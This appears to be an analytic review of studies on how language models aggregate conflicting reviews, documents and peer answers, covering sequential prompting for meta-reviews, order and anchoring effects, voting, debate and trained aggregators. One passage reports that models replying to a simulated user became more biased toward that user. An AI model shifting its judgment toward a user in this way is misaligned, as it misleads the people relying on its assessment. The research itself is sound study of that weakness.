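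### The Cognitive Alignment Framework

Chen and colleagues think that when a model sees all the reviews at once, the early ones act as anchors and agreement among several reviews pulls the model toward the majority. They expect a model that reads one review at a time to be harder to sway because it can adjust its opinion after each.

A model that weighed evidence perfectly would reach the same odds whether it read the reviews together or one at a time, and in any order. Reading them one at a time doesn't hide the majority either, since the model can still count two favourable reviews and one unfavourable one. Any benefit must therefore come from correcting a flaw in how the model reads.

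Chen and colleagues' method, the Cognitive Alignment Framework, uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

1. The model lists the strengths and weaknesses that each review mentions. These lists replace the full reviews in the later steps.
2. It reads the first list, with the reviewer's score and confidence, and states an opinion of the paper.
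3. It reads the next list, restates its opinion, and says whether the new opinion conflicts with its previous one.
4. If it reports a conflict, it names and explains the concepts behind the conflict, then restates its opinion. It repeats this until it reports no conflict, up to five times.
5. It carries the updated opinion forward and returns to step 3 for the next review.
6. After the last review, it judges the paper's novelty, soundness, clarity, advancement, compliance and overall quality, and accepts or rejects it.

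Chen and colleagues describe the conflict check as a comparison between the running opinion and the incoming review, but they prompt the model to compare its new opinion with its old one. A model that ignored a dissenting review could therefore keep its opinion, report no conflict and skip the slow step. In practice, reconsideration did become more common as the reviewers' scores diverged, up to a gap of five points, so the check responded to disagreement to some extent.

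### Two favourable reviews and a critical third

Chen and colleagues illustrate the framework with the colour-augmentation paper described earlier, whose reviewers gave it 7, 7 and 3. The model's assessment was favourable after the first review, and it reported no conflict after the second. The third reviewer objected that the authors had tested their method on artificially recoloured images, had used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and had ignored gamma encoding, which affects how image files store brightness. The model then reported a conflict involving four concepts: the recolouring method, the manipulated test data, the image resolution and gamma correction. It concluded that the paper needed more validation, reported that the conflict was gone, and rejected the paper, as the area chair had done. The model had accepted the paper when given the joint prompt.

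However, the critical review came last, and the slow step made the model go over that review's objections again. Three of the four concepts were that reviewer's complaints. If the critical review had come first, the conflict would probably have arisen when the model read a favourable review, and the slow step might have helped the paper. Running the same reviews in a different order would show whether the model was responding to the quality of the objections or to their position.

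The final prompt may also have contributed to the rejection. It calls the model a "strict and professional meta-reviewer" and reserves acceptance for papers that meet "the highest standards of academic excellence", a requirement the joint prompt doesn't include. The model repeated that phrase when it rejected the paper, writing that more work was necessary to meet those standards.

The case also shows that replacing reviews with lists of key points can distort them. The third reviewer complained that artificial test images would prove little about real lighting. The list shortened this to a concern about "artificial manipulation of the testing dataset", and the final verdict included the claim that the manipulation "raises some ethical concerns", although the reviewer had raised none.

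Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested a similar step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compared pairs of answers using only evidence they had extracted in an earlier call. Their verdicts agreed with human preferences 4 to 6 percentage points less often than when they listed the evidence and judged the answers in a single call. The models were also 8 to 10 points more likely to give inconsistent verdicts when the order of the answers changed.

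### What raised κ?

On the 50-paper test, the framework raised κ from 0.125 to 0.444 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.25 to 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B. κ is the share of a model's agreements with the majority that are correct, so the rise doesn't show that either model sided with the majority less often, although Chen and colleagues interpret it as less conformity.

A stricter prompt could raise κ by this much without changing conformity. In the invented sample used earlier, the majority wrongly accepts 10 papers, rightly accepts 16 and rightly rejects 24. A model that accepts every paper has a κ of 0.62, while one that rejects every paper has a κ of 1.00, because it agrees with the majority only on the 24 correct rejections. Neither model uses the reviews, yet their κ values differ by 0.38, more than the framework's gain for GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B.

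The framework changes the length of the reviews, how the model reads them, the amount of reasoning and the standard for acceptance together, and it adds the conflict check. Chen and colleagues report κ only for the joint prompt and the complete framework. Without a κ for plain sequential prompting, we can't tell whether reading the reviews in sequence contributed anything.

### Sequential reading without the additions

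Chen and colleagues tested plain sequential prompting on a different measure, using 300 papers. The model read the reviews one at a time, gave an opinion after each, and then wrote a meta-review based on those opinions. The researchers scored how well the sentiment of this meta-review on the six aspects of quality matched that of the human meta-review. If both meta-reviews have a label for every aspect, the score is the share of labels that match exactly.

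| Model | Joint prompt | Plain sequential prompt | Joint prompt with structured steps | Complete framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.375 | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.555 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.337 | 0.352 | 0.407 | 0.486 |
| GPT-4o | 0.436 | 0.404 | 0.590 | 0.558 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.508 | 0.493 | 0.569 | 0.569 |

Sequential reading slightly helped GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B and slightly hurt GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B. The average score fell only from 0.414 to 0.410. GPT-4o's drop was the largest change, and it amounts to only about one more mismatched label in every five papers. The complete framework scored much higher with all four models, so most of its advantage must have come from its other additions, or from combining them with sequential reading.

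The structured joint prompt follows the steps that Li, Lau and Hovy proposed for human meta-reviewers, but the model still reads all the reviews together. The prompt did better than the framework with GPT-4o and about as well with Qwen2.5-7B. At least some models can therefore get the same benefit from following orderly steps while reading all the reviews at once.

Part of the gain may come from differences in how the prompts specify labels. The structured prompt and the framework both list the permitted sentiments, from strong negative to strong positive, while the plain joint and sequential prompts leave the wording open. For the colour-augmentation paper, the joint prompt produced the label "neutral", which isn't on the list. A model that makes a similar judgement but uses a different label would lose points.

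This measure can't show whether reading the reviews one at a time reduces conformity, because a model could match the area chair's sentiment by following a majority that the chair also followed. Sequential reading might still change how often a model sides with a wrong majority, but these results give no reason to expect it.

### The first review as an anchor

In the framework, the model's first opinion is based only on the first review. If later reviews change that opinion too little, the first reviewer will have too much influence, and if they change it too much, the last reviewer will.

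Suppose a model keeps a running score for the colour-augmentation paper, moves it partway toward each new reviewer's score, and accepts the paper if it ends at 6 or more. To weigh three reviewers equally, the model must move halfway toward the second score and a third of the way toward the third. The table compares this model with two that each move by a fixed fraction.

| Movement toward each new score | Scores read as 7, 7, 3 | Scores read as 3, 7, 7 |
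|---|---|---|
| A quarter each time | 6.00, accept | 4.75, reject |
| A half, then a third | 5.67, reject | 5.67, reject |
| A half each time | 5.00, reject | 6.00, accept |

The model in the top row anchors on the first review, and the one in the bottom row gives too much weight to the last. Psychologists call these tendencies primacy and recency. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that Hogarth and Einhorn found people can show either, depending on the sequence of the evidence. The framework rejected the actual paper, which is consistent with both the equal weights and the recency in this example.

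Chen and colleagues looked for anchoring by estimating the weight of the first reviewer's score in the decision. It was 0.255 for GPT-4o with the joint prompt, 0.221 with the framework and 0.193 for the human decisions. The framework therefore reduced the gap between GPT-4o and the humans by about half, which they took as a sign of less anchoring.

With only 50 papers, this drop of 0.034 could easily be chance. Suppose the weights came from an ordinary linear regression, the first reviewer's scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and all the scores together explained 40% of the variation in decisions. Each weight would have a standard error of at least 0.03, about as large as the drop. The scale of the weights is also unclear because of the mismatch noted earlier between the logistic formula and the least-squares fit. In a linear model, a weight of 0.255 means that each review point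 adds 25.5 percentage points to the probability of acceptance, but in a logistic model it means that each point multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.29.

The reviews always appeared in the same order, so the weight may partly reflect who tended to be listed first. The human figure is a partial check, since the area chairs dealt with the same reviewers, but the chairs could also read the papers and the authors' replies. Chen and colleagues do not report the weight for plain sequential prompting, so their results do not show whether reading the reviews in sequence strengthens or weakens the anchor.

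Presenting documents together doesn't remove order effects. Naphade gave models the same balanced set of documents in two orders, and the models generally kept their initial belief more often when the supporting documents came first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence at different positions among nine neutral ones. That piece changed Qwen3's belief more when it came first, whether or not the model reasoned before answering.

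### The same evidence in one prompt or in several turns

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), which showed models up to 100 flips of a possibly biased coin, either all in one prompt or one per turn, and asked them to predict the next flip. The models were Llama 3 (3B, 8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B and 32B). Each flip resembles a very simple review because it favours one of two answers, and an exact formula gives the right response. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads after four heads and one tail is (1 + 4) / (2 + 5), or 71%.

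The format mattered most for the smaller models, whose predictions sometimes differed visibly between the two versions, and the gap shrank as the models got larger. When the flips arrived one at a time, the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently moved too far toward the more common outcome. Showing the flips one at a time therefore didn't stop the larger models from overstating the more common outcome. Because the best single prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads, a model that gives heads a probability near 100% may be picking the best answer without misjudging the coin.

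In two other tasks from the same study, models either only observed the evidence or also replied to a simulated user as the evidence arrived. Replying made the models more biased toward the user in social disputes and less accurate about the urgency of medical symptoms. The framework similarly requires an opinion after every review.

Studies have found that models perform much worse when information is spread over several turns of a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found an average performance drop of 30% to 40% for models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and Llama3.1-8B. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 deteriorated in similar ways. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) also found a drop in performance on psychiatric diagnosis, although it was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 than for Mistral 3.1 24B and Qwen3 32B.

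Splitting up the input probably hurts performance more in those tasks than in writing a meta-review. A model that gets a puzzle in pieces may commit to an answer before it has the facts it needs, whereas the first review of a paper is already a complete assessment. Training may also reduce the loss. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained a model to keep a short running memory of maths problems that arrived in pieces, and it outperformed models that worked from the full conversation.

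### What happens when the model can see its earlier opinion?

A model that reads the reviews in sequence usually has its earlier opinions in its context. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested what difference this makes in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then answered again after a second prompt, which usually included advice from another model and always stated that model's accuracy. In half of the conditions, the researchers hid Gemma's first answer by replacing it with "xx".

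Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer if the advice agreed with it or was missing. But Gemma gave opposing advice more weight than agreeing advice, and the stated accuracy of the advice didn't justify the difference. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to stick with an answer they could see.

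In a sequence of reviews, these two tendencies would work against each other. After two favourable reviews, a visible favourable opinion would make the model less likely to change its view, but a critical third review would influence it more than another favourable one would. The framework probably strengthens the second tendency, since it prompts the model about conflicts and then has it reconsider them.

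Seeing its earlier answer doesn't always stop a model from changing it. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 which of two patients should have priority for treatment. They then repeated the question with an added sentence about a difference between the patients, such as income or sex, that didn't change the stated chances of success. The model either saw its first answer or started afresh.

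The two versions differed clearly in 16 of 32 comparisons. In 11 of these, the added sentence shifted the model further toward the second patient when the earlier answer was visible. In the other five, the shift was larger when the model started afresh. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini shifted further with the answer visible in every clear case, while DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly shifted further when it started afresh. Some models may treat a repeated question with a new detail as a hint that the detail should matter. A sequential prompt that asks for a fresh opinion after each review could have the same effect.

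### When the majority speaks first

In debates between models, speaking order can help a majority of weaker models prevail over a stronger minority. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, formed teams of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, using ten pairings of seven models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral families. The three spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and a majority vote on their last answers decided the result.

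Xu and colleagues had a stronger model debate two copies of a weaker one. On questions where the two sides disagreed when they answered alone and the debate settled on one of their answers, the stronger model's answer won 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The weaker pair therefore won about twice as often when it spoke first. Overall accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. The weaker pair's agreement was poor evidence for its answer, since both were copies of the same model.

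Changing the order in a debate also changes the arguments, because the participants reply to one another, whereas the reviews in a meta-review are usually finished before the aggregator reads them. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which models received independently written viewpoints together, and the *later* viewpoints had more influence. Even the direction of the order effect seems to depend on the set-up.

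When the stronger model spoke last, telling it to be less agreeable raised its share of wins by 9.6 percentage points and the team's accuracy by 1.6 points. Making the weaker models more agreeable as well raised the stronger model's share further but lowered accuracy slightly, so the weaker models must have been contributing something useful.

In other debates, participants rarely change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), which tested models including Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, participants ended with their initial option in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. When the researchers instructed a challenger to disagree, Qwen3.8-27B endorsed its earlier position less strongly but mostly kept its answer. An aggregator might likewise mention a late reviewer's objection in its meta-review without changing its decision.

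A conference that uses sequential reading can check for this dependence on order by running the model on the reviews in different orders. Three reviews have only six orders, so the model could read them in all six, and a person could make the decision if the verdicts differed. Five reviews have 120 orders, so the conference would have to use a random sample.

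## Does judging each input separately before combining them help?

Judging each input separately can help a model keep an answer that only one document supports. It helps much less against a wrong majority, because the step that combines the judgments often just counts them. Asking the aggregator for an answer before it sees any assessments also gives weak protection if it can change that answer afterwards.

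### Two meanings of "independent"

Researchers use the same term for two designs. In *independent presentation*, the model judges each assessment separately. In *first-answer commitment*, the aggregator gives its own verdict before it receives any assessments.

Suppose four reviewers favour a paper and a fifth reports an error in its main proof. If the model reads each review separately, it checks the fifth against the paper without knowing that the other four reviewers missed the error, so their agreement can't make the objection look less credible. But the step that combines the verdicts may still count them and accept the paper 4–1. Reading the reviews separately also can't correct a mistake that all the reviewers share, and it prevents the model from noticing when one review answers an objection in another.

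With first-answer commitment, the model records a verdict on the paper before reading any reviews. This verdict shows whether the model disagreed with the majority. But the model then reads the five reviews together, so it sees the whole majority at once and may drop its verdict.

### One agent per document

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tested MADAM-RAG, a form of independent presentation for systems that search for documents and have a model answer from them. Each document goes to a separate agent, a copy of the same model, which answers the question from that document alone. An aggregator combines the answers into one and explains it. The agents then see the aggregator's output and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds, so only the first round is independent.

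In one example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One agent's document is about the basketball player, born in 1963, and another's is about a professor of the same name, born in 1956. A third agent's document gives a planted false birth year, 1998. The aggregator should report the first two years and leave out the third. Wang and colleagues counted a response as correct only if it included every correct answer and no false one.

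The table gives the percentage of correct responses on three sets of questions. Each FaithEval question has one correct answer and conflicting documents, each AmbigDocs question has several correct answers, and RAMDocs questions combine several correct answers with false and irrelevant documents.

| Model | FaithEval, joint prompt | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG | AmbigDocs, joint prompt | AmbigDocs, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, joint prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
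|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 27.3 | 43.1 | 54.2 | 58.2 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5 | 57.7 | 41.2 | 52.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 | 38.5 | 51.5 | 63.0 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG did better in every comparison, though on RAMDocs, the most realistic set, Llama's gain amounts to nine questions out of 500.

About two thirds of Llama's improvement on FaithEval came in the first round, before the agents could influence one another. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% with the joint prompt to 37.8% after that round and 43.1% after the full discussion. But having the model organize the evidence before it answers may be enough to produce the first gain, even if it sees all the documents together. Astute RAG, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, sorts all the documents into groups that agree and answers from the most reliable group. It reached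 37.1% without separate agents.

### When one answer has more documents

Another experiment directly tested the effect of how many documents support an answer. Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two correct answers, always gave one answer a single supporting document, and gave the other between one and three. None of the documents was false or irrelevant. When Llama3.3-70B read them in one prompt, its performance fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew. They attribute the drop to the model leaving out the answer with less support.

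Separate agents reduced this drop. Wang and colleagues report the change for MADAM-RAG only as an "average variance of 3.33". If that is the ordinary statistical variance of the three scores, in percentage points, the best and worst scores were about three to four and a half points apart, or roughly half the drop with the joint prompt. The number of documents rose from two to four, so some of either drop may come from the added documents. Comparing a 3–1 split with a 2–2 split would keep the number of documents constant.

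It makes sense that separate agents help here. An agent that has only the document about the professor will report 1956, and the aggregator then receives that answer as a short statement, which is harder to overlook than a sentence in a long prompt. The aggregator only has to mention both answers and doesn't have to reject either.

The task is harder when the better-supported answer is false. In a further test, one document supported each of two correct answers, and one to three others supported a false answer. Performance fell by 46% for both the joint prompt and Astute RAG as the number of false documents rose. MADAM-RAG also did worse, but it still had the best results. An agent that reads a false document accurately will report the false answer, so with three such documents the aggregator receives three reports of the false answer and one of each correct answer.

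### A verdict for each passage, then a vote

The simplest way to combine separate judgments is to count them. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, using 611 claims, 125 of them true, for which a web search had found evidence on both sides. The model either read five passages together and answered yes or no, or gave a verdict on each passage separately, with the majority verdict taken as the answer.

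The vote's accuracy was about 80% for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2-8B and Mistral-7B, about the same as the 79.5% that a system would get by calling every claim false. The joint prompt scored between 71% and 78%. Ge and colleagues also report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on true and false claims. From macro-F1 and accuracy together, we can work out how many claims of each kind the models got right.

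| Model and method | True claims recognized, out of 125 | False claims recognized, out of 486 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, joint prompt | 98 | 338 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, vote | 2 | 486 |
| Mistral-7B, joint prompt | 90 | 384 |
| Mistral-7B, vote | 2 | 484 |

Qwen-2's vote also recognized only two true claims.

Ge and colleagues point out that voting fails when misleading sources outnumber reliable ones. If three of five passages repeat a false report, a model that reads every passage correctly will produce a 3–2 vote for the false report. Because the model judges each passage separately, it has no majority to follow, but the vote still selects the majority answer, and reading more carefully can't change that.

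That can't be the whole explanation, because misleading passages are unlikely to have outnumbered reliable ones for 123 of the 125 true claims. The models probably also answered "no" when a passage didn't settle the question, and the vote magnified the effect. If each verdict on a true claim independently had a one-in-eight chance of being "yes", most of the five verdicts would be "yes" only 1.6% of the time, or for two claims in 125. In a joint prompt, one clear passage can outweigh four uninformative ones. A vote should therefore at least let the model abstain on a passage.

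Models that read all the sources together can also follow the majority. Ge and colleagues examined 50 of Llama's errors and found that the model frequently sided with three low-credibility sources against one authoritative source.

They also replaced the vote with a more careful rule. The model judged each passage along with a description of its source, then settled conflicts by comparing the reasons. It was told to ignore how many passages were on each side. Llama now recognized 77 of the true claims, but judging passages separately had no advantage over a joint prompt with the same kind of source descriptions and step-by-step reasoning. The joint prompt's macro-F1 was about the same for Llama (68.3, against 68.4 for separate judgments) and higher for Qwen-2 (67.8 against 64.4) and Mistral (73.9 against 64.5).

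### Where voting works

Voting works much better when the separate judgments are usually right. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer the same questions and combined the answers in different ways. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests, with ranges for discussions of two, three and five rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
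| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Independent answers, then a vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Discussion among all five, then a vote | 70.5–73.8% | 67.6–69.3% |
| A central agent combines the answers | 65.5–66.7% | 56.7–60.9% |

The central agent did worse than a single copy, so a model that combines answers can fail to use good ones. With Qwen, nearly all of the central agent's shortfall against the vote came from two maths tests. On simple arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time and the central agent at most 55%. With Llama, the central agent did worse than the vote on every test.

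Choi and colleagues use a model to explain why discussion adds so little. Each agent in the model keeps a count for every possible answer and adds one to an answer's count whenever a peer gives it. Suppose an agent's counts are six for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and its five peers are each right 60% of the time. On average, the agent adds three to the first count and two to the second. The right answer then has nine out of 15, which is still 60%. Some agents change their minds, but the average belief in the right answer stays the same.

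This result depends on right and wrong answers being equally persuasive. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat a vote under certain conditions. If the arguments for the right answer tend to be better, discussion should help, as it seems to have done for MADAM-RAG on FaithEval.

### An answer given in advance

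The two-round experiments described earlier all record the answer a model gives alone, which lets researchers measure later changes but doesn't prevent them. Large revisions still occurred, even when the first answer stayed in the conversation, as it did in Qu and colleagues' test.

Keeping a model's first answer visible helps some models stick to it. When an adviser disagreed with Gemma 3 12B in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the model changed its answer 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. The experiment tested only one adviser at a time, so the effect may be smaller against a majority.

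Seeing its own answer didn't make Gemma much better at weighing advice. Compared with an ideal reasoner, it overweighted opposing advice by a factor of 2.6 when its answer was hidden and by a factor of 2 when the answer was visible, after correcting for the extra confidence that came from seeing it. Without advice, Gemma was well calibrated when its answer was hidden but about 21 percentage points overconfident when it was visible. This overconfidence partly offset the excess weight Gemma gave to opposing advice, so showing the model its answer would also make its mistakes harder to correct.

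Gemma didn't simply copy the answer it saw, though. A model is less likely to keep a wrong first answer if it can check it. When the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one on a very easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, also found that models conformed more when answers were harder to check. They tested 23 open-weight models, which first answered alone and then saw four peers agree on a wrong answer. Models that had answered correctly switched to the peers' answer 22.8% of the time on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA (hard science questions), and 71.0% on SimpleQA (obscure facts).

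One of their remedies told the model to decide on the merits and keep its own answer unless it could name a reason to change it. On MMLU, this reduced the harmful revision rate by 4.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the beneficial revision rate by 10.7. An instruction to reflect, adapted from Weng and colleagues, reduced the two rates by 7.9 and 15.3 points, respectively. Both instructions made the models less likely to revise their answers, whether their peers were right or wrong.

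Step-by-step reasoning was the exception, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. There it lowered the harmful rate from 29.3% to 22.1% and raised the beneficial rate from 62.9% to 72.5%. It made no clear difference in subjects that mainly require recall. Hussain and Nielbo recommend having models work out an answer before they see their peers' answers, and Soffer and colleagues also recommend collecting independent judgments first. But Hussain and Nielbo's models could see the peers' answers while they reasoned, so the experiment did not test this order.

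These results suggest that, in a meta-review, having the model record only "accept" in advance would do little to protect against conformity. If a reviewer disputes the result, it would be more useful to have a record showing that the model checked the proof and what it found at each step.

### Fixing the weight of the model's own view

A procedure can also decide how much the aggregator's own verdict counts. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with seven agents judging 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. In the central version, six agents judge a claim separately and a seventh, the hub, reads their reports and gives a verdict. A formula outside the model then calculates a score:

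s = (αp₀y₀ + (1 − α)Σpⱼyⱼ) / (αp₀ + (1 − α)Σpⱼ)

Here y is 1 for a verdict of "false" and 0 for "true", p is the agent's stated confidence, the subscript 0 marks the hub, and α is the weight on the hub's own verdict. The group calls the claim false if s is at least 0.5. If all the agents are equally confident and α is 0.75, the hub's verdict counts three times as much as each peer's, so at least five of the six peers must disagree with the hub to overrule it.

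In the network version, every agent exchanges verdicts with its neighbours for up to ten rounds, and the same formula updates each agent's verdict. The table compares the hub with a fully connected network. Agreement is the share of the six agents that side with the hub's final decision or, in the network, the share that side with the majority, averaged over the rounds.

| Model | α | Hub accuracy | Agreement with hub | Network accuracy | Agreement in network |
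|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 67% | 62% | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 80% | 79% | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 75% | 74% | 77% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 69% | 63% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 82% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 77% | 75% | 80% | 83% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0 | 66% | 65% | 71% | 63% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.75 | 80% | 87% | 83% | 82% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 1 | 78% | 73% | 82% | 81% |

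Han and colleagues conclude that a fairly self-reliant agent does best. At an α of 0.75, the hub and the network differ by two or three points. The standard errors may be as large as nine points, so this difference is too small to rank them.

The hub's agreement figures also cast doubt on the effect of α. When α is 0, the decision is the six agents' vote, weighted by confidence, so except in near-ties no other decision could agree with more of them. Agreement should therefore be highest at 0 and fall as the hub gains weight, but it rises sharply. The six agents' accuracy varies with α too, from 62% to 80% for Llama, although they judge the claims before the hub does and never see its verdict. Something besides α must have differed between the conditions, and it may explain the hub's gains as well.

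Even with an α of 1, the hub isn't independent, because it has already read the six reports. A test of first-answer commitment would have to collect the hub's verdict before the hub reads the reports, and use that verdict in the formula.

A central model may also favour assessments that resemble its own. When GPT-3.5 was the central model, it agreed with 81% of the verdicts from other GPT-3.5 agents and 69% of those from GPT-4o agents, although the GPT-4o agents were more accurate. Han and colleagues call this an alignment bias, but copies of one model make the same mistakes, so they would agree fairly often even without influencing each other.

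### What the combining step can still use

Discussion can destroy information contained in agents' separate judgments. In one of Han and colleagues' cases, seven fully connected agents considered whether spiders run toward people for protection. At first, four correctly said no and three said yes. By the third round, all seven said yes, with confidence between 71% and 80%. A majority vote on their first answers would have been correct. The agents moved toward the minority answer, so this isn't conformity to a majority, but anyone who saw only the final answers would have thought the claim was settled, without knowing that the agents had initially disagreed.

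Independent judgments preserve the 4–3 split and each agent's reasons, which a combining rule can use in ways a simple vote doesn't. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) scores each retrieved passage separately and calculates how much they conflict. It answers directly if the passages agree, explains the disagreement if the conflict matters, and declines to answer if the evidence is too weak.

A rule can also compare the reasons behind the competing answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) introduces AgentAuditor, which examines the evidence at the points where the agents' reasoning diverges. A majority vote fails by definition when most answers are wrong. In such cases, when at least one answer was right, AgentAuditor chose it 65% of the time on school maths problems and 82% of the time on competition problems.

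Overruling a majority can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts both the votes that a method corrects and those that it spoils. AgentAuditor spoiled 2.7% of the correct majorities on the school problems and 8.3% on the competition problems. On the competition problems, it therefore improves on a vote only if there is more than about one wrong majority with a correct dissenter for every ten correct majorities. On the school problems, one for every 24 is enough.

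## Can a model learn to side with a correct minority?

Training can teach a model to combine conflicting answers better than majority voting does, at least in mathematics. One small model trained this way scored about four percentage points higher than majority voting on four competition tests, although much of the gain may come from problems where no answer had a real majority. Prompting works less well because it usually makes a model change its answer less often, whether the other answers are right or wrong.

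### Prompts that make a model stubborn

Qu and colleagues tried two remedies on the four small models in their test with six simulated peers. In the first, they told the model to think step by step, both when it answered alone and after it saw the peers' answers. In the second, they added a final turn asking the model to reflect on the conversation and on whether the question supported its current answer.

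| Prompt | Harmful revision, six wrong peers | Beneficial revision, six correct peers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Step by step | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflection | 41.2% | 33.4% |

(The ordinary rates differ slightly from those given earlier because they include prompts in which one peer had a title such as "team leader".)

Both prompts protected correct answers, but they also blocked many corrections. Whether they help overall depends on how often the peers are right when they disagree with the model. At these rates, reflection improves accuracy only if unanimous peers who contradict the model are right less than about 54% of the time. For step-by-step reasoning, the limit is about 58%. In the earlier example of five independent reviewers, a unanimous panel that contradicted the model's own reading was right 94.5% of the time, so either prompt would do far more harm than good.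 The prompts make more sense when the peers are copies of one model and their agreement is little more informative than a single vote.

The comparison is a little unfair to step-by-step reasoning, which probably also improved the first answers and so left the models with harder mistakes to correct.

When prompted to reason step by step, the model could see its earlier argument when it answered again, and it tended to stick to that argument. When all six peers were right, the models kept 50.3% of their wrong first answers, up from 27.4%. The reflection prompt often sent the model back to its first answer, undoing 48% of the harmful revisions and 30% of the beneficial ones, so it was somewhat better than the uniform caution that Qu and colleagues describe.

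Weng and colleagues found a similar trade-off in larger models. They replaced the standard prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", with personas that encouraged independent thinking. The independence rate, which counts answers that stay correct in both the Trust and the Doubt conditions, rose by about 11 points in both models, to 40.0% in Llama3-70B and 68.6% in Qwen2-72B. But both models became less likely to adopt a correct answer from the group. Weng and colleagues count this as reduced conformity, although it means the models kept more of their own mistakes.

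Asking the models to double-check their answers had a larger effect on Llama3-70B, whose independence rate rose from 28.6% to 68.5%. It partly backfired with Qwen2-72B, whose conformity rate rose from 30.5% to 45.0% in the Trust condition, where peers with a good record all give a wrong answer. Weng and colleagues explain that Qwen2-72B tended to drop its original answer after reflecting and adopt the group's.

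### Training a model to combine answers

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model to combine answers. The model, AggLM, started as Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. It reads a maths problem with eight attempted solutions, then writes its own solution. Its prompt includes a warning that any, all or none of the attempts may be correct, and instructions to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas.

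The training had four steps.

1. An unmodified Qwen3-1.7B wrote 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 problems, and Zhao and colleagues divided these into 16 sets of eight.
2. They labelled a set "hard" if its most frequent answer was wrong and "easy" otherwise. They kept all the hard sets and added one easy set for every two hard ones.
3. AggLM wrote eight combined solutions for each set. Each earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if it was not.
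4. The training algorithm then made solutions that had earned more than the average of their group more likely, and the others less likely.

The reward doesn't depend on how many of the attempts agree. AggLM gets a reward of 1 whether it follows seven correct attempts or sides with a single correct one against seven others.

Zhao and colleagues tested AggLM on problems from two years each of two American mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when Qwen3-1.7B wrote the eight attempts.

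| Method | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT24 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt alone | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Majority vote | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Untrained aggregator | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| AggLM | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| At least one of eight attempts correct | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

Without training, the same model with the same prompt did about as well as a vote, or slightly worse. After training, it beat the vote on all four tests. Extra practice at mathematics can't explain the improvement, because training Qwen3-1.7B to solve the same problems directly raised its AIME25 score only from 35.7% to 37.2%.

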